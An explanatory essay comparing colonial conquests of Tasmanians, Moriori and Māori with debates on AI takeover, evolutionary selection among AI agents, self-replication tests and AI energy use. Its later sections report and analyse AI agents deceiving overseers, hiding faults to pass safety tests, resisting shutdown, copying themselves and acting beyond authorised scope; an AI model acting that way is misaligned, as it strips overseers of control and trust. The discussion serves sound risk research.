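From about 1824, Aboriginal groups in Tasmania fought back against the colonists in what became known as the Black War. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts, and they caught two people. The historian Nicholas Clements, in *Tasmania's Black War* (2014), found evidence of only 306 specific killings of Aboriginal people between 1824 and 1831, and thought the true figure might not be much more than double that. He attributes most deaths to disease, fighting between Aboriginal groups and the chaos the colonists brought. Aboriginal people could not replace their losses, while a hundred new colonists arrived for every one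 they killed.

Counting only the killings understates the colonists' responsibility. People who have lost their hunting grounds and are hungry and on the run have fewer children and die more easily of disease, so many of the other deaths also resulted from the colonists taking the land.

The war ended with a verbal treaty, described in a review in the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014). The governor and a leader named Mannalargenna agreed that Mannalargenna's people would leave Tasmania for an island in Bass Strait and the government would care for them. The historian Henry Reynolds argued in 1995 that the government broke the spirit of this promise and that survivors had a claim to reparation. Keith Windschuttle replied that Tasmanians had no concept of land ownership and so could not have made a treaty. His objection doesn't explain why the governor wanted their agreement. Once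 the Tasmanians had left, they had no way to make the governor keep his promise, which is an example of the commitment problem.

About 200 survivors went into exile on Flinders Island. Darwin reported 111 people there in 1834. The colonial authorities moved the remaining people to Oyster Cove in southern Tasmania in 1847, and by that December only 46 were left. The exiles had very few children. Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, and many descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the smaller islands.

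### The Moriori and a one-sided peace

The Moriori live on the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand. Hundreds of years ago they swore to give up killing, a vow known as Nunuku's Law, as Denise Davis and Māui Solomon write in Te Ara.

In late 1835, a European ship brought about 900 people of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the Chatham Islands. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, the first party of about 470 landed on 17 November, most of them sick after a crowded trip with too little food and water. The ship's second party arrived 18 days later. The newcomers had guns and recent experience of war, and they walked across the islands claiming the land.

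A thousand Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods, and they prevailed. According to the Te Ara account of the invasion, the newcomers then killed around 300 people and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, when slavery ended, many from introduced diseases. According to the encyclopedia article *Moriori genocide*, the population fell from about 1,700 in 1835 to about 100 in 1870.

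Nunuku's Law had kept the peace for centuries among people who all accepted it, but it could not protect them from people who didn't. We can't tell whether fighting would have saved the Moriori, who had no guns and no experience of war. Their best chance was probably in the 18 days when most of the newcomers on the islands were ill, but that period had passed by the time the newcomers' intentions were clear.

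In 1870 a colonial court awarded nearly all of the land to Ngāti Mutunga because they had conquered it. The Moriori later brought a claim against the New Zealand government and signed a settlement in 2020 that took effect in 2022, as National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports.

### The Māori and the treaty

The Māori faced the same empire as the Tasmanians but from a much stronger position. In 1840 New Zealand had perhaps 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans, and most tribes had bought muskets. That year the British persuaded more than 500 chiefs to sign the Treaty of Waitangi. The English text transferred sovereignty to the Crown, but the Māori text gave it only a right to govern and promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands.

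The settlers soon outnumbered Māori. In the wars of the 1860s, Māori fighters built trenches and bunkers that withstood heavy artillery, and Britain needed more than 10,000 soldiers at the peak of the fighting. The government then confiscated over a million hectares, and a new land court turned tribal land into individual shares, which were easier for settlers to buy. Māori now hold only about 5 per cent of New Zealand as Māori land.

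Darwin thought the Māori were dying out. He cited counts of 53,700 in 1858 and 36,359 in 1872, a fall of 32 per cent in 14 years. At that rate, fewer than 1,000 would have remained by about 2001. But the population began to recover around 1900, as resistance to the new diseases built up and public health improved. In the 2023 census, nearly 890,000 people identified as Māori. Darwin's figures may have been roughly right for his time, but he wrongly assumed that a people who began to decline would generally go on declining until they were extinct.

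The treaty did little for the Māori while they were losing their land. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed it as a "simple nullity". But the written promise remained, and in 1975 Parliament created a tribunal to hear claims under it. Many tribes have since won apologies, some land, and payments worth a small part of what they lost. The Moriori also brought claims to the tribunal, even though their attackers had been Māori tribes.

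### What decided the outcome

| Weaker side | What the stronger side wanted | Power to retaliate | Use of the stronger side's law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers of central Europe | farmland, probably not the rivers | unknown | none known | absorption after about 2,000 years |
| Peoples of Mexico and Peru | labour, tribute and silver | strong at first, then much reduced | some success in colonial courts | survival in large numbers under foreign rule |
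| Aboriginal Tasmanians | grazing land | a few years of raids | almost none | near destruction, with surviving descendants |
| Moriori | land and slaves | renounced | settlement after 185 years | near destruction, then partial recovery |
| Māori | land | strong until the 1860s | a treaty, enforced late | recovery in numbers, without most of the land |

When conquerors wanted labour rather than land, the conquered had some protection, but less than we might expect, because a master's need for labour protects workers only if he can't easily replace them. The Spanish had a reason to keep Mexican villages going because they needed the labour, yet the people of Hispaniola and the Moriori died in large numbers while their masters were using them as workers.

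Disease strongly influenced whether the newcomers replaced a people or merely ruled it. Britain governed India for almost two centuries without replacing its population, which had already been exposed to most of Europe's diseases. In much of tropical Africa, malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans faster than they could settle. Darwin made an exception to his rule for places with a "deadly climate".

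Societies that could retaliate held out longer and won better terms. The clearest example is the Mapuche of southern Chile, who took up horses and destroyed the Spanish towns in their country after 1598. They also had no emperor for the Spanish to capture. In 1641 Spain accepted a river as the frontier, and the Mapuche remained independent for more than two centuries, until modern rifles and railways made it practical for Chile to conquer them, which it did between the 1860s and the 1880s.

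Divisions within the weaker society usually helped the stronger one. Some Māori tribes fought for the British Crown, and Aboriginal groups in Tasmania fought each other as well as the colonists. But the Moriori stayed united and still lost almost everything, so unity doesn't help a society that has no means of resisting.

Law helped mainly where the stronger side had made a promise and some of its people later wanted to keep it. This took more than a century in New Zealand, and another stronger party might never include such people. All these factors also tended to occur together. A large population could fight harder, survive epidemics better and get a treaty, so a handful of cases can't show how much each factor mattered.

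### How many peoples survived?

Four of the five rows in the table describe peoples who still exist. The United Nations commission for Latin America counted 826 Indigenous peoples there in 2014, and the United States recognises more than 570 tribes. The share of peoples that survived is unknown because nobody has a reliable count of those that disappeared. Epidemics often reached them before anyone wrote down their names.

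Hardly any of the weaker societies kept their land or full self-rule. Justin Farrell and colleagues (2021) compared historical and present-day tribal lands in what is now the mainland United States and found that the tribes had lost nearly 99 per cent of their land. More than two in five of the tribes in their historical records have no recognised land there today. By the ecologists' definition, a people that declined and then recovered has coexisted with its conquerors, but most of these recoveries depended on the conquerors allowing them.

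### Conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has drawn a different lesson from the same period. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes three small groups of Europeans who defeated much larger powers:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled the Aztec capital two years later.
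- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and governed through puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly so, and that Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. He also credits the conquerors' diplomatic and strategic skill, which probably came from experience, since Spain and Portugal had been conquering islands and ports for generations. The conquerors also fought each other, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over. It might instead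 advise one human faction, help that faction win, and end up as the real ruler.

One objection is that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. This is a good reply for the early stages in Mexico, but it works less well for Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. Afonso's example is also limited because he took ports rather than empires. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

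Local allies are a bigger complication. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. This was partly a war among Mexican peoples, many of whom hated Aztec rule and expected to gain from its fall. Kokotajlo counts winning such allies as part of the conquistadors' skill, but they could have refused, and Cortés could not have won without them. The allies had little reason to foresee how many Spaniards would follow, and Spain later broke its treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

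The conquistadors failed more often than Kokotajlo allows when he denies that their successes were a few among many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men, four of whom reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto lost around half of his 600 men in what is now the south-eastern United States, and the Mapuche held out for centuries. These places had no single capital to seize, and the invaders never won enough lasting allies. So Kokotajlo's cases show that a small party with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society, particularly a divided one with a single ruler to capture, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

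## Would artificial agents evolve to compete with humans?

The AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that people who fear power-hungry machines overlook that machines have no evolutionary ancestry, so natural selection has given them no drive to dominate. Cortés and Pizarro, by contrast, crossed an ocean because they wanted gold and rank, which people want partly because of how their ancestors evolved.

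Some writers answer that a machine could seek power without having evolved to want it, because power and survival help with almost any goal. Others argue that AI systems are subject to natural selection too, and could acquire the drives of evolved creatures.

### Variation, inheritance and reproduction

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some kinds of individual must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, so they can apply to software.

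| Condition | In finches | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | beaks of different depths | rival models, successive versions, and copies that users have retrained or given new instructions |
| Inheritance | genes | copied weights, and the data, code and training recipes that developers reuse |
| Differences in reproduction | more surviving chicks | more running copies, and more successors built from the same weights or recipe |

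Deployment takes the place of survival for an AI system. A model that customers like runs on more servers, and its developer usually builds the next version in a similar way. So AI systems meet the conditions for selection at least loosely, much as Lo and Zhao argue. It is much less clear which traits this selection favours.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects natural selection among AI agents to favour traits that are bad for people. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts with competition between companies and between armies. A company saves money by letting an AI agent run its advertising. Managers check the agent's work at first, but after a year without mistakes they stop, because checking is slow and their rivals have given it up. Later they give the agent vaguer goals, then a bank account, then the power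 to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals.

Some owners restrict their agents more tightly than others. One tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents usually behave alike, but occasionally the looser instructions allow a profitable move that the stricter ones rule out. Other companies then copy the more profitable agent. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents that deceive their overseers, gather influence and make themselves hard to switch off, for example by becoming essential to a power grid.

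In the last step, AIs design their own successors. An AI generation might take minutes, compared with decades for humans, so the AI population could change faster than anyone could correct it. Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they spread with little regard for humans. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) describes some amount of misalignment as "inevitable given natural selection".

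The argument does not assume that any developer wants a selfish machine. A careful developer can't prevent the outcome alone either, because less careful ones will supply the agents that spread. But it does assume that looser restrictions pay. If breaking a rule gains an agent's owner g, and brings a penalty F with probability p, the rule-breaker comes out ahead on average only when

g > pF.

Courts and customers can keep the penalty for detected deception (F) high. A company that finds its agent lying to customers may also wonder whether it lies to managers. Hendrycks's argument is more convincing if agents become good at concealment, because that lowers the chance of detection (p).

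### Why animal altruism might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation, from ant colonies to human friendship. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain it and argues that they would not make AIs cooperate with people.

Animals often help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c,

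where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is one half. Between a person and an AI it is effectively zero, so this mechanism gives an AI no reason to help however large the benefit. Between two copies of one model it is 1, so kin selection could produce AIs that help each other at people's expense.

Animals also return favours. In the standard model of reciprocity, helping pays when

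w > c/b,

where w is the probability of another meeting and b is now the value of the favour that comes back. Suppose helping a person costs an AI 10 units of computing time. If the person can return help worth 20, the AI does better by continuing to help whenever another meeting is more likely than not. If the person can return only 5, w would have to be 2, which is impossible for a probability. Reciprocity would therefore fail once people had too little to offer. Reputation has the same weakness, since a bad name among people costs little if people have little to give.

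Competition between groups can also favour cooperation, because groups whose members cooperate often beat groups whose members cheat. But it would favour groups that include both AIs and people only if the people contribute something to the group.

These models assume that nobody controls the payoffs. A developer who deletes every AI that harms people makes helping people a condition of being copied, even if those people can offer little in return. Hendrycks himself proposes shaping AIs' motivations, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. His critics say that developers already do much of this.

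### Breeding instead of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Dog breeding and the evolution of a virus both meet them, but the results are very different. They borrow Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Most animals inherit their traits only from their parents and change in small steps, while AI developers copy ideas from their rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Above all, mutations are blind, whereas engineers have some idea of what a change will do.

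Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares evolving AI with bacteria that share genes for drug resistance. Bacteria adapt very well despite their mixed ancestry, so copying from rivals sets AI apart from living things less than it may seem. Engineers' foresight is a bigger difference, because it lets people choose the direction in which AI evolves.

Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, Boudry defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control. For thousands of years, people have killed or prevented from breeding any dogs that attacked humans. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals only because their breeders wanted that. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this standard, AI systems are thoroughly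 domesticated. Customers and regulators want helpful and obedient machines, and developers select for those traits, sometimes so strongly that the systems become annoyingly cautious.

Competition between companies does not necessarily favor unsafe AI. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to aviation and nuclear power, which are also risky technologies in commercial markets. Airlines compete fiercely, but an airline whose planes crash loses its passengers. This comparison works best when the buyer suffers from the failure and can trace its cause. Buyers have much less reason to reject an AI system that harms strangers, or one whose failures appear only years later.

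Boudry and Friederich concede that if highly capable AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection would favour the ones best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. Such AIs would resist reprogramming and shutdown, which the two philosophers call a grave danger to human societies. Domestication doesn't rule this out. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped from human control, points out that domestication is not always one-way. In the United States, for example, the feral pigs that dig up crops descend largely from farm animals.

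### Traits that breeders did not choose

Breeders who control reproduction may still get traits they didn't want, because selecting for one trait often selects for others too. Choosing the hens that lay the most eggs, for instance, can favour birds that bully their cage-mates. This problem was simple to fix once the cause was understood. William Muir (1996), a geneticist at Purdue University, bred instead from the groups of hens that did best together. Within a few generations, annual mortality in shared cages fell from 68 per cent to 9 per cent.

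*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect in AI agents. Each simulated market held 20 agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

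In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, while in the other, wrong answers cost nothing but an agent paid one unit for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a successful agent's prompt reworded by a language model. The language model had no information about what the market rewarded.

Over the 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market where mistakes cost money, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market where tokens cost money. The model gets such sums right mainly when it writes out its working, so the agents that saved the most money were usually wrong. At first, the average agent in the market where tokens cost money wrote about 309 tokens per round, which would bankrupt it in about five rounds. By the end, the average was 160 tokens per round, and an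 agent writing that many could last about 17 rounds. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single original prompt.

The rewording itself didn't cause the collapse. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, a change that could have been chance. The agents weren't scheming either, since they didn't know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory.

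This is good evidence that a market can change how AI agents behave in a way nobody chose, but not that markets produce agents that compete with people. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never dealt with each other. Customers would also soon stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten. The risk is greater where customers can't check the answers or don't bother to. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a real case in which developers trained models to win human approval, and the models learned to flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

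### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. The paper distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In breeder scenarios, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, AIs copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common. This distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and feral AI.

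Small ecosystems already exist inside computers. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Short programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started it with a program 80 instructions long. Parasites that he had not designed soon appeared. They were only 45 instructions long because they lacked the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved resistance, which Ray had not designed either.

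Evolving AI could also change much faster than animals do. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he developed at work, because what an animal acquires during its life rarely reaches its genes. An AI agent that learns a useful trick can pass it on directly to every later copy, through its weights or stored notes. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI could also improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. This would make its evolution less Darwinian in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but not safer, because an AI that used foresight to spread itself would speed up the process they fear.

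Müller and colleagues find the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring. Breeding cattle for milk and meat had little effect on farmers' ability to control them, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people have kept control of other species largely because they were ahead in that ability. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have spent decades making chess computers stronger, far beyond any grandmaster, without making them harder to control. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a wish to dominate. But a chess program never has to deal with anything outside the board, and the example doesn't settle whether people could control a system that wants something they oppose.

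### Boudry's commentary and the reply

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it is. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents write new versions of themselves. Boudry pointed out that humans chose the coding tests that determine which versions have successors.

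Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding could go wrong even with humans in charge. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. If testers watch it do 10,000 tasks, the probability that they see no failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

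The model would therefore probably pass. If customers then gave it ten million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 of them. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers see mainly outward behaviour and that this carries some risk. He adds that dog breeders worked successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a hidden flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy, so it can harm many more people at once than a single dangerous dog can.

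The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AIs could gain leverage over people and use it to obtain further abilities, including self-replication. Boudry replies that language models merely reproduce the deceptive behaviour of the people whose writing they learned from. He argues that a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving anyone because its spread doesn't depend on deception. When developers catch deceptive behaviour, they train against it.

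This is probably true of a single conversation, but it is less convincing over several generations of models. Developers release models that pass their safety tests and withhold or retrain those that fail. If some models pass by hiding a fault, developers will copy the fault into later models. Training against the deception that developers detect can leave better-hidden deception in place. No one knows how often this happens, but better tools for inspecting a model's internal workings would make it less likely.

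Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They still disagree, mainly about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues say that the worst outcomes experts consider possible should guide policy, so regulators should not wait for proof. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution has done harm before, for example when countries suspended a COVID vaccine that would have saved lives. His objection is much weaker against a ban on self-replicating agents, because few people would lose anything from such a ban.

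### Who decides today which models get copied?

Developers of the most capable commercial models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights on servers they control or rent, and choose which versions to run and which to retire. Customers influence these choices. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because many people missed its warm manner. People's fondness for a trait thus kept the model running, much as it might preserve a breed of dog. But the decision remained OpenAI's, and it removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

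Open-weight models are different because anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and share them. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming, since the models are easy to copy and many users with different aims shape which ones spread. Some users select for attention-grabbing output, and others for skill at cyberattacks. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders. Medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and their varied aims produced many kinds of plant.

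Boudry is right that selection by many humans is not the same as blind selection. But although a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, nobody can recall every downloaded copy. Once a model has been released for download, preventing the ecosystem scenario would require restraint from every user with the means to start it. Müller and colleagues want control over reproduction to be centralized and complete, which would be hard to achieve with freely available weights.

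AI systems also write a growing share of the code for their successors. As long as people decide what to train and release, this is still a breeder scenario, but the breeders understand less of what they are breeding.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An ecosystem scenario requires AIs that can reproduce without human help. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five advanced models for the abilities this would take, such as obtaining resources, making copies and keeping the copies running. The best model usually succeeded within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that none of the five was a credible threat, because they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long.

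The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. The tests were simplified, and the institute thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. It had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. These reassuring findings come from models from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about the newest ones.

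Müller and colleagues regard the threat as more immediate. In their reply, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers and made unauthorised copies there. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, including by breaking into other organisations' systems.

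A system that copies itself once has not started to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose checking AI systems for five properties:

- they can start new copies without human help;
- changes to their prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later copies;
- something produces variation, such as rewriting or retraining;
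- some versions spread more than others, whether through test scores, sales or skill at evading control;
- they can act on the outside world, for example through web browsers, rented computers or robots.

Many agents already have several of these properties. They mainly lack the ability to keep copying themselves while people try to stop them. That supports Boudry's view of the present, since people still decide which models survive. But the remaining barriers are computer security and gaps in the models' skills, which could change much faster than a wild species evolves.

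### If some did escape

Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He doesn't expect this to end the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, he argues, and computer viruses have spread for decades without a true catastrophe because defenders keep adapting. He argues that people would use docile AIs to hunt the feral ones.

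The comparison with parasites is weak, because a parasite needs its host but a competitor doesn't need its rival. Introduced cats and rats have wiped out many island species. Boudry recognises that early humans helped drive many large animals to extinction, but answers that those animals had no defenders as clever as their hunters, whereas people would have domesticated AIs on their side. This is his best argument, but it requires those AIs to stay loyal and to be at least as capable as the feral ones.

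Müller and colleagues warn that attempts at control could also make feral AIs harder to remove. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and an imperfect campaign against feral AIs would likewise spare those best at evading it. We can learn little about this danger from the history of computer viruses because, as Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses copy themselves without mutation and so don't evolve resistance. A person usually has to write a new virus once defenders learn to block the old one.

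## Would people and machines need the same resources?

AIs need several of the same resources as people. If they used only things people don't need, they would not crowd people out, even if they copied themselves freely.

| Need | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | food, about 100 watts per body | electricity from any source |
| Water | fresh water for drinking, washing and crops | mainly for cooling, and other methods exist |
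| Air | oxygen | none, and oxygen corrodes metal |
| Temperature | a narrow range | a much wider range, if the chips can shed their heat |
| Land | mostly farmland | sites for data centres, power plants and mines |
| Materials | nutrients, building materials, some metals | silicon, copper and many rarer metals |

The main resources that both people and machines need are energy, land and water. Machines can also harm people through the atmosphere without needing it themselves, for instance by burning gas for power.

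### How much energy machines use now

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17 per cent, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity.

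World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 TWh, according to the think-tank Ember, cited in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of it. Their 1.75 exajoules (EJ) made up 0.3 per cent of the total energy supply, which the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts at just over 600 EJ. Their share of useful energy was higher, because burning fossil fuels wastes roughly two-thirds of the energy in them, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

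These figures include email, films and banking as well as AI, and nearly all of the AI was working for human customers. They therefore measure the energy people use for computing, not energy that a rival has taken from them.

People and machines do not yet have to divide a fixed supply of energy, because the supply is still growing. Solar generation rose by 30 per cent in 2025, and the increase, about 640 TWh, was more than all data centres used. Local grids are less flexible. The IEA says that new data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, but can lower them where there is spare capacity, because a large, steady customer helps to pay for the power stations and lines. When they lower prices, the competition coefficient α is negative, meaning that the data centres benefit their neighbours.

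AI's energy use has kept growing despite better efficiency. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but people now ask AI to do far more. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

### Land and water

Data centres use a small share of the world's water. The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI put their consumption at about 560 billion litres a year, including the water that power stations use to generate their electricity. Farms, industry and homes withdraw roughly 7,000 times as much. But water is expensive to move, so a data centre in a dry place still competes with its neighbours for it.

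In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data-centre complex, after residents objected to how much water and power it would use in a desert. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needs much less water. Such systems generally use more electricity, so the change shifted some of the competition from water to electricity. This dispute was between groups of people, so it differs from competition with an autonomous species, which would not have needed the council's approval.

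Data centres take up little land, but generating their electricity can take a lot. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of site, averaged over day, night and the seasons. At that rate, today's data centres would need about 5,500 square kilometres of solar farms, a tiny fraction of the world's cropland. Machines that used as much energy as humanity does now would need 1.9 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Mexico.

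### Doubling every four years

The following is arithmetic, not a forecast. At 17 per cent a year, energy use doubles every

ln 2 / ln 1.17 ≈ 4.4 years.

Starting from 1.75 EJ in 2025, data centres would pass these marks if that rate never changed:

| Mark | Energy per year | Doublings | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use | 600 EJ | 8.4 | 37 |
| Output of solar farms on all the world's land | 47,000 EJ | 14.7 | 65 |
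| Waste heat that warms Earth by 6°C | 330,000 EJ | 17.5 | 77 |
| All sunlight reaching the ground | 3 million EJ | 20.7 | 91 |

For the last row, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that Earth intercepts 5.47 million EJ of sunlight a year, and slightly more than half of that reaches the ground.

The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. If data centres already used twice as much electricity as the IEA estimates, every date would come only 4.4 years sooner. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, which would move the first mark from 37 years to 43. Growth of 3 per cent a year would move it to almost 200.

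Growth of 17 per cent is unlikely to last for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of human writing to train on. The IEA reports shortages of grid connections and memory chips. But most of these would slow growth by making it unprofitable for companies that sell to people. It is less clear that they would stop machines that built their own power plants and wanted the output for themselves.

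### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that anyone uses ends up as heat, whether it runs a chip or a kettle. Earth gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express the warming as

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1.

T₀ is Earth's average temperature without the waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15°C), and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight Earth reflects, about 0.3.

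Waste heat, Q, is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. It hardly matters yet compared with the greenhouse gases that people have added, which trap 2.7 watts per square metre. To warm Earth by 6°C, Q would have to reach about 20 watts per square metre, more than 500 times its present level.

Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C because some ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of 6°C could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. A rise of 12°C could make much of the planet too hot and humid for human bodies to cool themselves. With a rise of about 42°C, Earth could begin to lose its oceans. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

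Solar power reduces the warming, because most of the light that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, solar power cuts the warming by at most 70 per cent, which delays the 6°C mark in the table by about eight years.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat could bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They apply 15 per cent annual growth to all the energy the world uses, although only data centres are growing that fast. Applying the same growth to data centres alone gives about 106 years.

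Heat would also limit people more than machines. Chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person, so a warmer planet would make machines harder to cool long before it stopped them from working. People and their crops would reach their limit first. Machines that used a great deal of energy near people could therefore remove them through waste heat alone, without taking any of their food or land.

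### Bardi's treeline

The heat would do no harm if the machines were somewhere else. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, predicts that they will move. Bardi, who writes about resource depletion, compares people and machines to grass and trees. Trees usually shade grass out, but grass survives above the treeline, where it is too cold for trees. Solar panels work best in deserts such as the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people live, and badly in rainforests, monsoon regions and the far north. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

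Bardi expects most machines to leave even the deserts. A solar panel in orbit can receive 1,360 watts per square metre almost continuously, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Chips in space need shielding from radiation and large surfaces to shed their heat, but Bardi thinks these problems can be solved. Machines would still need metals, but they could mine them on the Moon, Mars or asteroids and avoid having to lift them out of Earth's strong gravity.

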